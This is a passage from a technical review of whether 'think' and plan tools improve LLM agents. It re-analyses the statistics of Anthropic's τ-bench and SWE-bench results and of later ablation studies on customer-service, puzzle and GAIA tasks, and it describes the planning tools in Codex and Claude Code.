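Neither company cited a test in which the tool had stopped helping. The new advice rests on the reasonable assumption that a model trained to reason between tool calls gains little from a separate tool for reasoning. Anthropic's March post compared the tool with built-in reasoning on τ-bench, but it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason only before its first tool call.

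### Where a think tool could still help

The case for a think tool is clearest when a model has no built-in reasoning, or none between tool calls. Developers can also turn reasoning off in some models, which OpenAI suggests for voice applications and other uses where every delay matters. With a think tool, such an agent would take extra time only when it called the tool.

A developer may also want a record that people can read. The harness receives the text of a think call exactly as the model wrote it, whereas providers have gradually hidden built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Today no setting returns the original text, and the newest Claude models return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic says summaries help prevent misuse. OpenAI doesn't show the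 original text either, and its summaries can be sparse. In the o4-mini run about Olympic cities, 18 of the 19 reasoning steps had no summary. A readable thought is useful for oversight only if it matches what the agent does.

Thoughts in think calls are plain text, so they are also easier to carry from one model to another. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops the earlier reasoning because Opus 5.5 can't read it. OpenAI drops reasoning when a conversation moves to a different model family and, from GPT-6.2 on, when the harness has edited the text before that reasoning. Thoughts in think calls remain after either change as long as the harness keeps the calls.

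Finally, a think tool gives the developer some control over when the agent reasons. The developer can instruct the agent to call the tool after every lookup, for example, or before any change to an order. Many APIs also let a developer force the model to call a named tool. But on Claude models that accept this option, the model does no built-in reasoning before a forced call, so the thought replaces that reasoning instead of adding to it. Six recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject forced calls, so on those a developer can only ask for the thought in the prompt.

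## The first reported gains, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The claim that a think tool improves an agent comes mainly from experiments in Anthropic's March 2025 post. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no built-in reasoning between tool calls.

### The scores on τ-bench

At the τ-bench airline, Anthropic compared four setups. The baseline agent had neither a think tool nor extended thinking. The other three agents had extended thinking, the think tool, or the think tool plus a prompt written for the airline. In the shop, Anthropic left out the version with the special prompt. These are the pass^k scores, the share of tasks on which k attempts in a row succeed:

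| Setting | Setup | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Think tool and prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
| Airline | Think tool | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Airline | Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Airline | Baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Shop | Think tool | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.626 |
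| Shop | Extended thinking | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.548 |
| Shop | Baseline | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.583 |

In the text of the same post, Anthropic gives the airline scores as 0.570 for the tool with the prompt and 0.370 for the baseline, a relative gain of 54%. The figures in the table give a gain of 76%. The table is probably more accurate, because the news site Data Phoenix reported the same 58.4% for the airline and 81.2% for the shop when the model came out in February.

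The launch scores came from an agent that had the tool, which Anthropic then called a "planning" tool. In the launch announcement, reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*, Anthropic says it also raised the limit on steps per conversation from 30 to 100, as it later did for Claude 4. If the baseline kept the old limit, it might have run out of steps on some tasks. That could explain only a little of the difference, since most conversations took fewer than 30 steps even with the tool, and only one took more than 50.

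### What the optimized prompt asked for

The prompt instructs the model to call the think tool after it receives tool results and before it acts or answers the user. In the call, the model should list the rules that apply to the request, confirm that it has all the information it needs, verify that the planned action complies with the policy, and check the tool results for mistakes.

Two worked examples follow. One is the thought about three tickets to New York and their baggage fees, which also appears in the earlier ready-made script. It then covers the payment rules. A booking can combine at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, all of them must be in the customer's profile, and the customer forfeits any money left on the certificate.

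In the other example, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The model notes that it needs the user ID, the reservation number and the reason. It then lists what to check: whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if not, what the ticket class and insurance allow, and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

So the examples show the model how to use the tool and also restate rules that matter for common airline requests. Anthropic doesn't report which tasks it used to refine the prompt. If it used the same 50 tasks, the score overstates how well the agent would do with new customers. Including test tasks in the worked examples is a more serious problem, and in December 2025 Princeton removed the results of an agent whose examples did this from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. Anthropic's examples look invented (the canceled flight is "ABC123").

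### What each comparison isolates

The think tool alone raised the airline score by 7.2 percentage points, about as much as extended thinking alone. Adding the prompt as well raised it by another 18.0 points, for a total gain of 25.2 points.

Anthropic reports no setup in which the agent got the policy examples without the tool. It could have added the examples to the airline's policy or asked the model to write the same checks as ordinary text. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the 18 points depends on the tool. The examples may have helped by restating the rules or by improving the model's thoughts, and the instruction may have made it think more often. Anthropic doesn't report how many think calls the model made in either setup.

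A later experiment suggests that reminders can help without a think tool. In *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a helper model inserted a short summary of the relevant rules before an agent changed the database. This raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on a corrected version of the airline tasks from 58% to 68%.

The shop comparison isolates the tool's effect better, because the two agents differed only in whether they had the tool. The tool raised the score by about 3 points, while extended thinking scored slightly below the baseline. Anthropic's explanation is that the airline's rules were harder, so the model needed examples of how to think there, whereas a space to think was enough in the shop.

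### How many trials, and how much chance

Anthropic gives neither the number of trials nor any error margins for τ-bench, but readers can work out both from the tables. If Anthropic ran every task five times, pass^5 is the share of tasks that succeeded all five times. With 50 airline tasks, pass^5 must be a multiple of 1/50, or 0.02, and pass^1 a multiple of 1/250, or 0.004. The airline results for all four setups fit this pattern, as do the remaining airline values and, after rounding, the retail values. The 0.570 and 0.370 in Anthropic's text are not multiples of 0.004, so they probably come from different runs.

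Five trials per task also make it possible to recover how often the agent solved each task. With the tool and the prompt, a pass^5 of 0.340 means that 17 of the 50 tasks succeeded every time. A task with four successes adds one fifth to the count behind pass^4, because only one of its five possible sets of four attempts contains no failure. That count is 0.356 × 50 = 17.8, so four tasks must have had exactly four successes. Repeating the step down to pass^1 gives the full distribution:

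| Airline tasks solved this often in five trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tool and prompt | 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Think tool | 13 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Extended thinking | 16 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Baseline | 20 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

On the airline tasks, the tool alone reduced the number of tasks that failed every time but did not increase the number that succeeded every time. Its lead over the baseline shrank from 7.2 points at k = 1 to zero at k = 5. Anthropic writes that the improvements from the tool held up to k = 5. They did on the shop tasks, and on the airline tasks when the tool was combined with the prompt, but not on the airline tasks with the tool alone.

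Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that combines the two sources of error in a score, the variation between attempts and the small number of tasks. With $n$ tasks and $K$ trials of each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}$$

where $x$ is a task's true success rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt at it.

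When every attempt scores 0 or 1, both variance terms can be calculated from the tables. One attempt at a task with success rate $x$ has variance $x - x^2$, which averages across tasks to pass^1 minus pass^2, or 0.126 for the airline baseline. The variance between tasks is pass^2 minus the square of pass^1, or 0.096. A single run through the 50 airline tasks therefore has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Five runs reduce it to 4.9, and no number of runs can reduce it below 4.4. For the 115 retail tasks, the standard error falls from 3.8 points with one run to 2.9 with five.

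If we ask only whether the tool helped on these particular tasks, the error in the difference between two setups comes only from variation between attempts. If we ask whether it helps with airline or shop requests in general, the choice of tasks adds error too.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, tool against baseline | 7.2 | 3.3 | up to 7 |
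| Airline, tool and prompt against tool | 18.0 | 3.4 | up to 7 |
| Airline, tool and prompt against baseline | 25.2 | 3.3 | up to 7 |
| Shop, tool against baseline | 3.0 | 1.7 | up to 4 |

The last column gives an upper limit because the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. Miller recommends comparing two agents task by task, which removes this shared difficulty from the error. Anthropic published only totals, so the exact figure is unknown.

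As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. The airline gain with the prompt is well above two standard errors, both for these 50 tasks and for airline requests in general. The gain from the tool alone is just above two for these 50 tasks, but may not be for airline requests in general. The shop gain, which comes from the cleanest comparison on τ-bench, doesn't exceed two even for the 115 tasks that Anthropic used, so chance could explain it.

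### Errors in the airline tasks

τ-bench also marks some correct conversations as failures. When Cuadron and colleagues checked every task by hand, they found answer keys that break the airline's own policy. One key has the agent send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer doesn't want to do. Another books tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, when the instructions call for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson.

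In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks, the customer's instructions also left out details that the scoring depended on. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", while the benchmark accepts only one of them. Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the airline tasks as faulty. Its companion, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only the other 26 and mentions further faults, such as requests that were impossible because their dates had passed.

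Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. The airline limit can't be absolute, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the tool and the prompt solved 44 of the 50 airline tasks (88%) at least once. Success on many of the faulty tasks probably depended on luck, such as picking the card listed in the answer key.

An agent can also pass many of the airline tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of them. In these tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Anthropic's baseline agent scored lower, at 33.2%. An agent that never acts passes the same tasks every time,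 so its pass^5 is also 38%, higher than the 34% for Anthropic's best setup.

All four of Anthropic's setups faced the same tasks, but the errors may not have affected them equally. An agent that lists the rules before acting may refuse more forbidden requests, which would rightly raise its score, but it would lose points on tasks where the answer key breaks the policy.

The size of such effects is hard to predict. Cuadron and colleagues tested their full set of safeguards (the rule reminders, user confirmation and a shortened history) on both versions of the airline tasks. GPT-5 gained 17.3 points on the original tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones, while Claude Sonnet 4's gain rose from 4.7 points to 8.2. Anthropic's 25.2-point gain could also shrink or grow on corrected tasks.

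### The test on SWE-bench Verified

For coding, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a version of the think tool, along with tools for running commands and editing files. This agent solved 62.3% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic counted 11 of the problems as failures because they didn't work on its infrastructure. To measure the think tool's contribution, Anthropic compared 30 "samples" with the tool to 144 without it. The tool improved performance by 1.6% on average (Welch's t = 6.71, d = 1.47).

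Welch's t is the difference divided by its standard error. If 1.6% means percentage points, the standard error is 0.24 points and the true gain is probably between 1.1 and 2.1 points. The effect size d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual samples, so that standard deviation must be about 1.1 points.

Anthropic doesn't define a sample, but it is most likely the score of one full run through the benchmark. The small spread almost rules out a single attempt at one problem, which would score either 0 or 100. At a success rate of 62%, such scores would have a standard deviation of about 49 points, and a difference of 1.6 points would produce a t of only about 0.2. The inference that a sample is a full run agrees reasonably well with *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which reports standard deviations above 1.5 points between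 full runs of other agents on SWE-bench Verified.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a comparison needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. If Anthropic's samples were full runs, it had enough to detect a gain of 1.6 points.

The statistical evidence is therefore much stronger for the coding result than for the shop result, though the coding gain is small, at 1.6 points, or 8 problems out of 500. The effect size, d = 1.47, is very large by the usual standards because it compares the gain with the variation between runs, which is small when each run averages 500 problems.

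The t-test also can't rule out other differences between the two groups of runs. Anthropic says it isolated the effect of the tool, but doesn't say when it made the runs or whether the rest of the harness stayed the same. The tool's description also included guidance on when to stop and compare possible fixes, so even this test measured the combined effect of the tool and that guidance.

### Anthropic's advice

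Anthropic based its advice about when to use the tool on these results. It found no improvement on tasks that needed a single tool call or several parallel ones, or on tasks where the instructions imposed few constraints and the model already did well. It published no scores for these cases.

Anthropic also advised developers to write examples for their own field and to put long instructions in the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the context. It had found that long instructions worked better there than in the tool's description, but again gave no figures. It added in a footnote that the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved with the same setup.

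Anthropic argued that adding the tool has little downside, because although it makes the prompt longer and uses some output tokens, it doesn't affect the agent's behavior unless the model decides to use it. That is a fair description of the tool alone, but the τ-bench evidence that the tool alone helps is weak. It doesn't fit the setup with the large airline gain, where the prompt told the model to think after every tool result before doing anything else.

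## Later tests that add or remove a think tool

Li and colleagues tested *enforced thinking*, which requires an agent to call the think tool before every step. This is stricter than the rule in Anthropic's airline prompt. Most of their agents did worse with enforced thinking than with no think tool. Two other studies from 2026 each removed an optional think tool from an agent. One agent got worse, and the other showed no detectable change.

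### Enforced thinking in service tasks

Li and colleagues tested five models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and on tasks from the ToolSandbox benchmark, in which a user asks an assistant to do things on a simulated phone. ToolSandbox rates from 0 to 1 how closely a run matches a list of expected milestones, and Li and colleagues counted any rating above 0.9 as a success. The think tool had its standard description, and the user couldn't see the thoughts. Each agent attempted every task three times.

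The table gives pass^1 in percent, first without the tool and then with enforced thinking.

| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.06 → 59.71 | 43.33 → 35.33 | 39.29 → 41.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.33 → 65.51 | 44.00 → 52.00 | 46.73 → 45.24 |
| GPT-5 | 74.78 → 69.57 | 50.67 → 42.00 | 24.85 → 28.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.01 → 63.48 | 50.00 → 49.33 | 41.52 → 41.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.77 → 66.67 | 45.33 → 40.67 | 38.10 → 37.05 |
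| Average change | −4.4 | −2.8 | +0.8 |

Enforced thinking raised the score in 5 of the 15 comparisons and lowered it in 10. The effect could differ between tasks even for the same model: GPT-4.1 lost 7.8 points on the shop tasks and gained 8.0 on the airline tasks.

Li and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, but we can estimate them from pass^1 and pass^2, as with Anthropic's results. Let $v$ be an agent's pass^1 minus its pass^2, and $n$ the number of tasks. With three attempts per task, the standard error of the change on these particular tasks is

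$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{without}} + v_{\text{enforced}}}{3n}}$$

On the shop tasks, GPT-4.1's pass^2 fell from 63.48% to 52.46%. The two values of $v$ are 0.0985 and 0.1305, which give a standard error of 2.6 points. Its pass^1 fell by 7.8 points, or three standard errors. DeepSeek-V3.1's loss on the shop tasks, GPT-5's loss on the airline tasks and GPT-5's gain on the phone tasks also exceed two standard errors. (The phone scores are all multiples of 1/672, which fits 224 tasks with three attempts each.) GPT-5's loss on the shop tasks and GPT-4.1's gain on the airline tasks are almost exactly two standard errors. Chance alone should produce about one difference of at least two standard errors in 15 comparisons, so enforced thinking probably helped in some cases and hurt in others.

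The clearest result is the average loss of 4.4 points in the shop, with a standard error of 1.2. The average changes on the airline and phone tasks are within two standard errors of zero. The four models that did worse in the shop also became less consistent, with pass^2 falling by 8 to 14 points and pass^1 by 4 to 8.

Li and colleagues told the model to answer quickly and intuitively in one version and to analyze every step at length in another, but neither instruction solved the problem. More thinking did not reliably improve the results or lengthen the messages to the user, and in several cases the messages became shorter.

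Li and colleagues had no condition in which calling the tool was optional, so their results don't show that offering it does harm. They also don't report whether they raised τ-bench's limit of 30 steps per conversation, as Anthropic did. A think call before every step roughly doubles the number of steps. If they kept that limit, some long conversations would have ended before the agent had finished, lowering the score for a reason unrelated to the quality of its thinking.

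### Information the customer never received

Li and colleagues propose a different cause. A service agent knows things the customer doesn't, such as the shop's rules and the contents of the database. When the customer has to make a decision, the agent needs to share the relevant facts. Li and colleagues call this *information disclosure*. The agent can organize these facts in a private thought without telling the customer any of them.

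Their main example is the customer with the garden hose. Without a think tool, GPT-4o warned her that it could cancel only the entire order. With enforced thinking, it first wrote a thought noting which orders contained the items she wanted to return and that the order with the hose was still pending. The thought also included a plan to confirm the refund method and the reason for the cancellation. GPT-4o then asked her to confirm that she wanted to cancel "the pending garden hose order". She said yes and explained that she had ordered the hose by mistake. In the printed exchange, GPT-4o never told her that the other items in the order would be cancelled too.

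Li and colleagues present this as a case in which the agent recorded the relevant context privately and left the constraint out of its message. But the constraint isn't in the printed thought either. The agent had it in context as part of the shop's policy, and seems to have overlooked it while planning what to ask, rather than thought of it and not told the customer.

To measure disclosure, Li and colleagues defined five kinds:

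- correcting a customer's false belief about the current situation
- listing the available options
- stating a constraint, such as the rule about whole orders
- explaining a consequence, such as the size of a refund
- volunteering facts that the agent has looked up

GPT-4.1 then labeled every message from the agent. It was given the policy and the visible conversation but not the agent's thoughts or tool calls, and it could mark a kind of disclosure as present only if it quoted the exact words that contained it. When GPT-4.1 labeled the same messages twice, this quotation rule raised its agreement with itself on constraints from 0.71 to 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with human labels.

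### Rewriting failed conversations

If missing information causes failures, adding it should prevent some of them. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the shop and at the airline:

1. They looked for tasks that a model had failed at least once with enforced thinking and solved at least once without the tool. This gave them 214 pairs of a failed and a successful conversation.
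2. In the failed conversation, they found the agent's first change to the database, such as a cancellation or a refund.
3. They went back to the last message before that change in which the agent had left a decision to the customer.
4. They compared this message with its counterpart in the successful conversation. A model then rewrote the failed message to include the facts it lacked.
5. They replaced the original message with the new one and let the agent and the simulated customer continue from there.

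In one failed conversation, a customer wanted to return a garden hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots, all from the same order. The shop allows either a return or an exchange per order. The agent had listed both requests and asked the customer to confirm them. The rewritten message added that the agent could process only one type of request and asked which one the customer preferred.

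The rewriting might help only because the message becomes longer or the agent gets another chance, so Li and colleagues also tried a longer version with no new facts. In a third version, they added material from the agent's own thought in the failed conversation. For a fourth, they reran the task with enforced thinking until the agent succeeded, then added material from its thoughts in the successful run. In the cases they used, this took at most three tries.

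| Added to the message | First change corrected | Whole task solved |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no new facts | 6.08% | 19.00% |
| The agent's own thought | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| Missing facts from a successful run without the tool | 11.74% | 20.25% |
| Thoughts from a successful run with the tool | 16.35% | 25.55% |

The first column covers only conversations in which the agent's first change was wrong. The percentages are consistent with 159 such conversations, each continued three times. The agent corrected its first change in 56 of these 477 continuations when given the missing facts, compared with 29 when given the longer wording. This difference is probably not due to chance.

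However, it hardly affected the final result. Across the 214 conversations and 642 continuations, the agent solved the task 130 times with the missing facts and 122 times with the longer wording. But in the shop, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved only 11.64% of tasks with the missing facts, compared with 25.93% with the longer wording. Li and colleagues point out that the final result is a noisier measure because an agent can still make mistakes after a correct first change.

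Adding the agent's own thoughts to the message helped no more than adding extra words. In the conversation about the boots, the agent noted in its thought that all three items were in one order and that the new boots were available, but it didn't mention the rule against combining a return with an exchange. As in the hose example, showing the customer the thought would not have told them the rule. If agents often recorded such rules privately and then failed to pass them on, adding their thoughts to the message should have helped more.

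Thoughts from successful runs had the largest effect, but they came from an agent that solved the same task correctly, so they may have revealed the solution. Most of their advantage over the missing facts came from DeepSeek-V3.1 in the shop, where they corrected the first change in 28.03% of cases, compared with 11.36% for the missing facts. For GPT-4o in the shop, the two rates were identical.

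It is also unclear whether the new facts changed the customer's behavior, the agent's, or both. The rewritten message becomes part of the agent's context, so telling the customer that the agent can't combine a return and an exchange also reminds the agent of the rule. The agent might then act correctly whatever the customer says.

Finally, the comparison doesn't establish that thinking reduces disclosure, because each pair matched a failed conversation with enforced thinking to a successful one without the tool. The failed conversations most often lacked corrections of false beliefs and statements of constraints, but failures without the tool might lack them just as often. Li and colleagues don't report how often each kind of agent disclosed information across all conversations.

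### Asking the agent to disclose more

A developer can change an agent's instructions but can't rewrite its messages by hand. Li and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to interact actively with the user and "disclose as much information as possible" about the database and any possible changes. They ran this version on all the shop and airline tasks.

They also tried two new descriptions of the think tool. One directed the model's thoughts to the state of the database and its next action, and the other to what the user needed to know to make an informed decision. These are the combined pass^1 scores for the shop and the airline:

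| Setup | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No think tool | 57.78% | 64.65% |
| No think tool, disclosure prompt | 60.61% | 64.85% |
| Enforced thinking | 52.32% | 59.19% |
| Enforced thinking, disclosure prompt | 57.58% | 62.63% |
| Enforced thinking about the next action | 52.73% | 61.62% |
| Enforced thinking about the user's needs | 55.56% | 60.20% |

With enforced thinking, the disclosure prompt recovered nearly all of GPT-4o's loss and about two thirds of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Both models still scored below their no-tool baselines, GPT-4o by only 0.2 points. Both did best with the disclosure prompt and no think tool.

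With the prompt, GPT-4o recovered fully from the drop under enforced thinking on the airline tasks, but only partly on the shop tasks. Its airline score with enforced thinking rose from 35.33% to 48.00%, above the 43.33% it reached without the tool. Its shop score rose from 59.71% to 61.74%, still below the 64.06% it reached without the tool.

If enforced thinking does harm by suppressing disclosure, the disclosure prompt should help agents with enforced thinking more than agents without the tool. It did, by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, but each difference has a standard error of more than 3 points, so both differences could be due to chance. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason about the state of the conversation and plan its next move before replying, raised GPT-4o's score without the tool to 60.00%, almost as high as the disclosure prompt did. Some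 of the disclosure prompt's benefit may therefore come from any instruction that makes the agent pay closer attention to the conversation.

The new tool descriptions also support the explanation only weakly. The one that asked the model to think about the user's needs worked better than the other for GPT-4o but worse for DeepSeek-V3.1, and neither brought either model back to its baseline.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model simulating the customer had caused the lower score. They repeated GPT-4o's runs with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 as the customer, and enforced thinking still lowered the combined score, from 56.16% to 51.31%.

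### Removing an optional think tool

Moghe and Chin tested the tool on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which involve no customer. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off and split the work between two kinds of agent. Five "explorers" study the example grids and write up the patterns they find. Five "definers" read these summaries, and each writes a program that should turn the first grid of every pair into the second. The harness runs the programs on the examples, ranks them by how many they get right, and submits the two best distinct answers.

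Both kinds of agent had an optional think tool. Moghe and Chin removed it from the definers only and ran the system on the same 400 puzzles. Pass@2 fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, or from 230 solved puzzles to 207. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −9.00 to −2.50 percentage points.

The definers could still reason in writing without the think tool, because the call that submits a program has fields for the code, a summary of the rule and the reasoning behind it. So the test measured what a think tool adds to an agent that already has a reasoning field. The tool also let the definers compare the explorers' findings before they decided to submit anything.

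Removing the tool also cut the cost per puzzle from $0.25 to $0.17. Over 400 puzzles, the definers' think calls therefore cost about $32 and yielded 23 more solutions, at roughly $1.40 each. That is more than the system's average of $0.43 per solved puzzle. Moghe and Chin also let the definers send out new explorers after a failed attempt, which raised pass@2 by 9.75 points but was more expensive, at about $3.80 per additional solution.

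The saving means the definers wrote and reread less text without the tool. Moghe and Chin note that they can't separate the effect of the extra text written with the tool from the effect of having a private place to write it.

They ran each version only once and estimate informally that scores vary by about 2 points between runs. A single run's results already include the luck of each attempt, and their interval reflects it, so their warning that the interval leaves out variation between runs is too cautious. The interval would miss only a disturbance that affected a whole run, such as a change at the company hosting the model.

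The way Moghe and Chin tuned their system could make the think tool look better than it is. They chose the number of explorers, their sampling settings and the number of definers by comparing 45 versions on the same 400 puzzles, all with the think tool. They didn't repeat the search without it. The full system's score may therefore include some luck from the selection, and a system tuned for definers without a think tool might have lost less than 5.75 points. Moghe and Chin reran their main designs with a second model, Qwen3-235B, but removed the think tool only with DeepSeek V3.2.

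In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which parts of a harness an agent could do without, since harnesses tend to grow as developers add tools and instructions. One harness they examined was OpenHands, open-source software for agents that use a computer. They divided it into 27 modules, including an optional think tool, and switched the modules off one at a time. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with its built-in reasoning disabled, attempted 50 GAIA questions once with each version.

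Without the think tool, the agent answered 60% of the questions correctly. Gao and colleagues compared this with the median result of all 27 reduced versions of the harness on each question, not with the complete harness. Nearly all of these versions still had the think tool, so the median is a reasonable substitute for an agent with the tool. It also scored 60%, so the average difference was zero, and a test of whether removing the tool lowered accuracy gave a p-value of 0.500.

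A difference of zero on 50 questions doesn't mean that the tool had no effect. The uncertainty depends on how many questions the two sides answered differently, which the paper doesn't state. For most other modules, however, we can work it out from the score and the p-value:

| Module removed | Score | p-value | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 44% | 0.022 | 12 | 4 |
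| Fetching web pages | 54% | 0.042 | 3 | 0 |
| Tool for submitting the final answer | 58% | 0.371 | 5 | 4 |
| File editor | 70% | 0.971 | 1 | 6 |
| Think tool | 60% | 0.500 | equal numbers | equal numbers |

Most removals changed the result on four to eight questions. If removing the think tool did the same, with as many questions gained as lost, the standard error is between 4 and 6 points, and the true effect could be as large as about 8 to 11 points in either direction.

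The test had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if the true loss was at least about 10 to 14 points. If removing the tool truly lowered the score by 5.75 points, as it did in the puzzle experiment, the test would have missed the loss roughly 60 to 75% of the time. The shop gain of about 3 points that Anthropic reported would have been even harder to detect.

Gao and colleagues later removed the think tool again while cutting the harness down in steps, using 60 different GAIA questions with three attempts each. After removing twelve modules, they removed the tool together with two sets of instructions, one for troubleshooting and one for setting up software. Successes fell from 55 to 53 out of 180 attempts. This result also gives no sign of a large effect, but removing the instructions at the same time could have hidden an effect of removing the tool, in either direction.

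Gao and colleagues don't report how often the agent used the think tool. Removing the tool made the system much cheaper in the puzzle experiment, but in OpenHands the average token count without it was 483,000 per question, about the same as for the other reduced versions. The agent may rarely have called the tool, in which case removing it would have changed little more than the list of tools in the prompt.

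### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Li and colleagues | Moghe and Chin | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Required before every step | Optional | Optional |
| Models | Five, two of them (GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b) built to reason | DeepSeek V3.2, built-in reasoning off | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, built-in reasoning off |
| Task | Customer service and phone tasks | Visual puzzles | Research questions |
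| User who must be informed | Yes | No | No |
| Score with the tool, compared with none | Lower in 10 of 15 comparisons | 5.75 points higher | No detectable difference |

**Optional or enforced use** is the most obvious candidate. An agent that chooses when to think can skip the thought before a simple lookup, but one that must think before every step often does so when it has nothing to work out. In the shop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with an optional tool, and four of the five models in the later experiment did worse with an enforced one. The models also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement. None of these studies ran the same model on the same tasks with no tool, an optional tool and an enforced one.

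**The need to inform a user** fits part of the pattern. The average score clearly fell in a setting with a customer and clearly rose in one without. But failing to explain constraints should do the most damage in the airline tasks, which have the more intricate rules, and GPT-4.1 gained 8 points there. The average score also didn't fall in the phone tasks, which involve a user, and Anthropic's best result came from an agent that served airline customers.

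The evidence on whether **the type of model** matters is mixed. Developers now recommend think tools mainly for models without built-in reasoning, and Moghe and Chin's result supports this. But enforced thinking lowered the shop scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no built-in reasoning, about as much as it lowered GPT-5's.

In *AgentArch*, Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma (2025) found a pattern closer to the advice. They built two simulated office tasks, each with 60 requests and eight attempts per request. In the simpler task, an agent checks whether an employee has enough leave for a requested vacation and then processes the request. Adding two "thinking tools" raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 70.8% in its best setup, and Claude Sonnet 4's, with reasoning disabled, from 64.4% to 68.5%. The rate for o3-mini, which has built-in reasoning, rose only from 55.8% to 56.7%.

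The two tools differed from ordinary think tools. One was for calculations, and the other was for organizing the information the agent had collected. The leave task requires counting days and comparing balances, so the calculation tool could help with the task itself. Bogavelli and colleagues always switched the two tools on together, so the test can't separate their effects. The 22-point gain was also specific to one setup. The tools made little difference when GPT-4.1 worked as a team of several agents, and they had little effect on any model in the harder task, in which the agent had 31 tools and had to decide which customer requests to handle itself and which to pass on to a person.

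Whether a think tool helps may depend more on the kind of difficulty a task poses than on the model. In the puzzles, the definers have all the evidence in their context, and the hard part is finding a rule that fits it, which writing out and comparing possible rules can help with. Many GAIA questions turn on facts that the agent has to find, so even a well-used think tool has less room to help. Removing web search lowered OpenHands's score by 16 points.

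## Tools that record plans and task lists

An agent working through a long task has to keep track of what it has finished and what remains. Many harnesses give it a *plan tool*, whose argument is a plan or task list that the agent writes and updates. The simplest plan tools only record the list, much as a think tool records a thought. Other harnesses show the agent its current list before every step, which is a stronger intervention than recording the list alone.

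### How a plan tool works

OpenAI's Codex has a plan tool named `update_plan`. The code change that introduced it, *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, included instructions for the model to start each task by submitting a short list of one-sentence steps, each marked "pending", "in progress" or "completed". Exactly one step should be in progress until all the work is done. Whenever the model finishes a step, it should call the tool again with the new statuses. If the plan itself changes, the model should submit the revised steps and an explanation.

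Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a bug in a program that reads date formats. The agent's first call might list "find the cause" as in progress, with "change the code" and "run the tests" as pending. Once it has found the cause, it resubmits all three steps, with the first completed and the second in progress. If it then finds the same bug in another file, it adds a step for that file and explains why.

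Codex shows each list to the user with a progress bar and an icon for every step. The call has no other effect, and a comment in the source code reads, "This function doesn't do anything useful." The benefit comes from requiring the model to write its plan, as the call's argument, in a form that a program can display. This early version was a trace-only tool, since nothing the agent did later depended on the display.

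Claude Code's first to-do tool, `TodoWrite`, also replaced the whole list on every call. An agent that submits five steps at the start and resends them after finishing each one therefore writes 30 items in total. *Claude Code Tools* lists `TodoWrite` among the program's 18 tools in December 2025.

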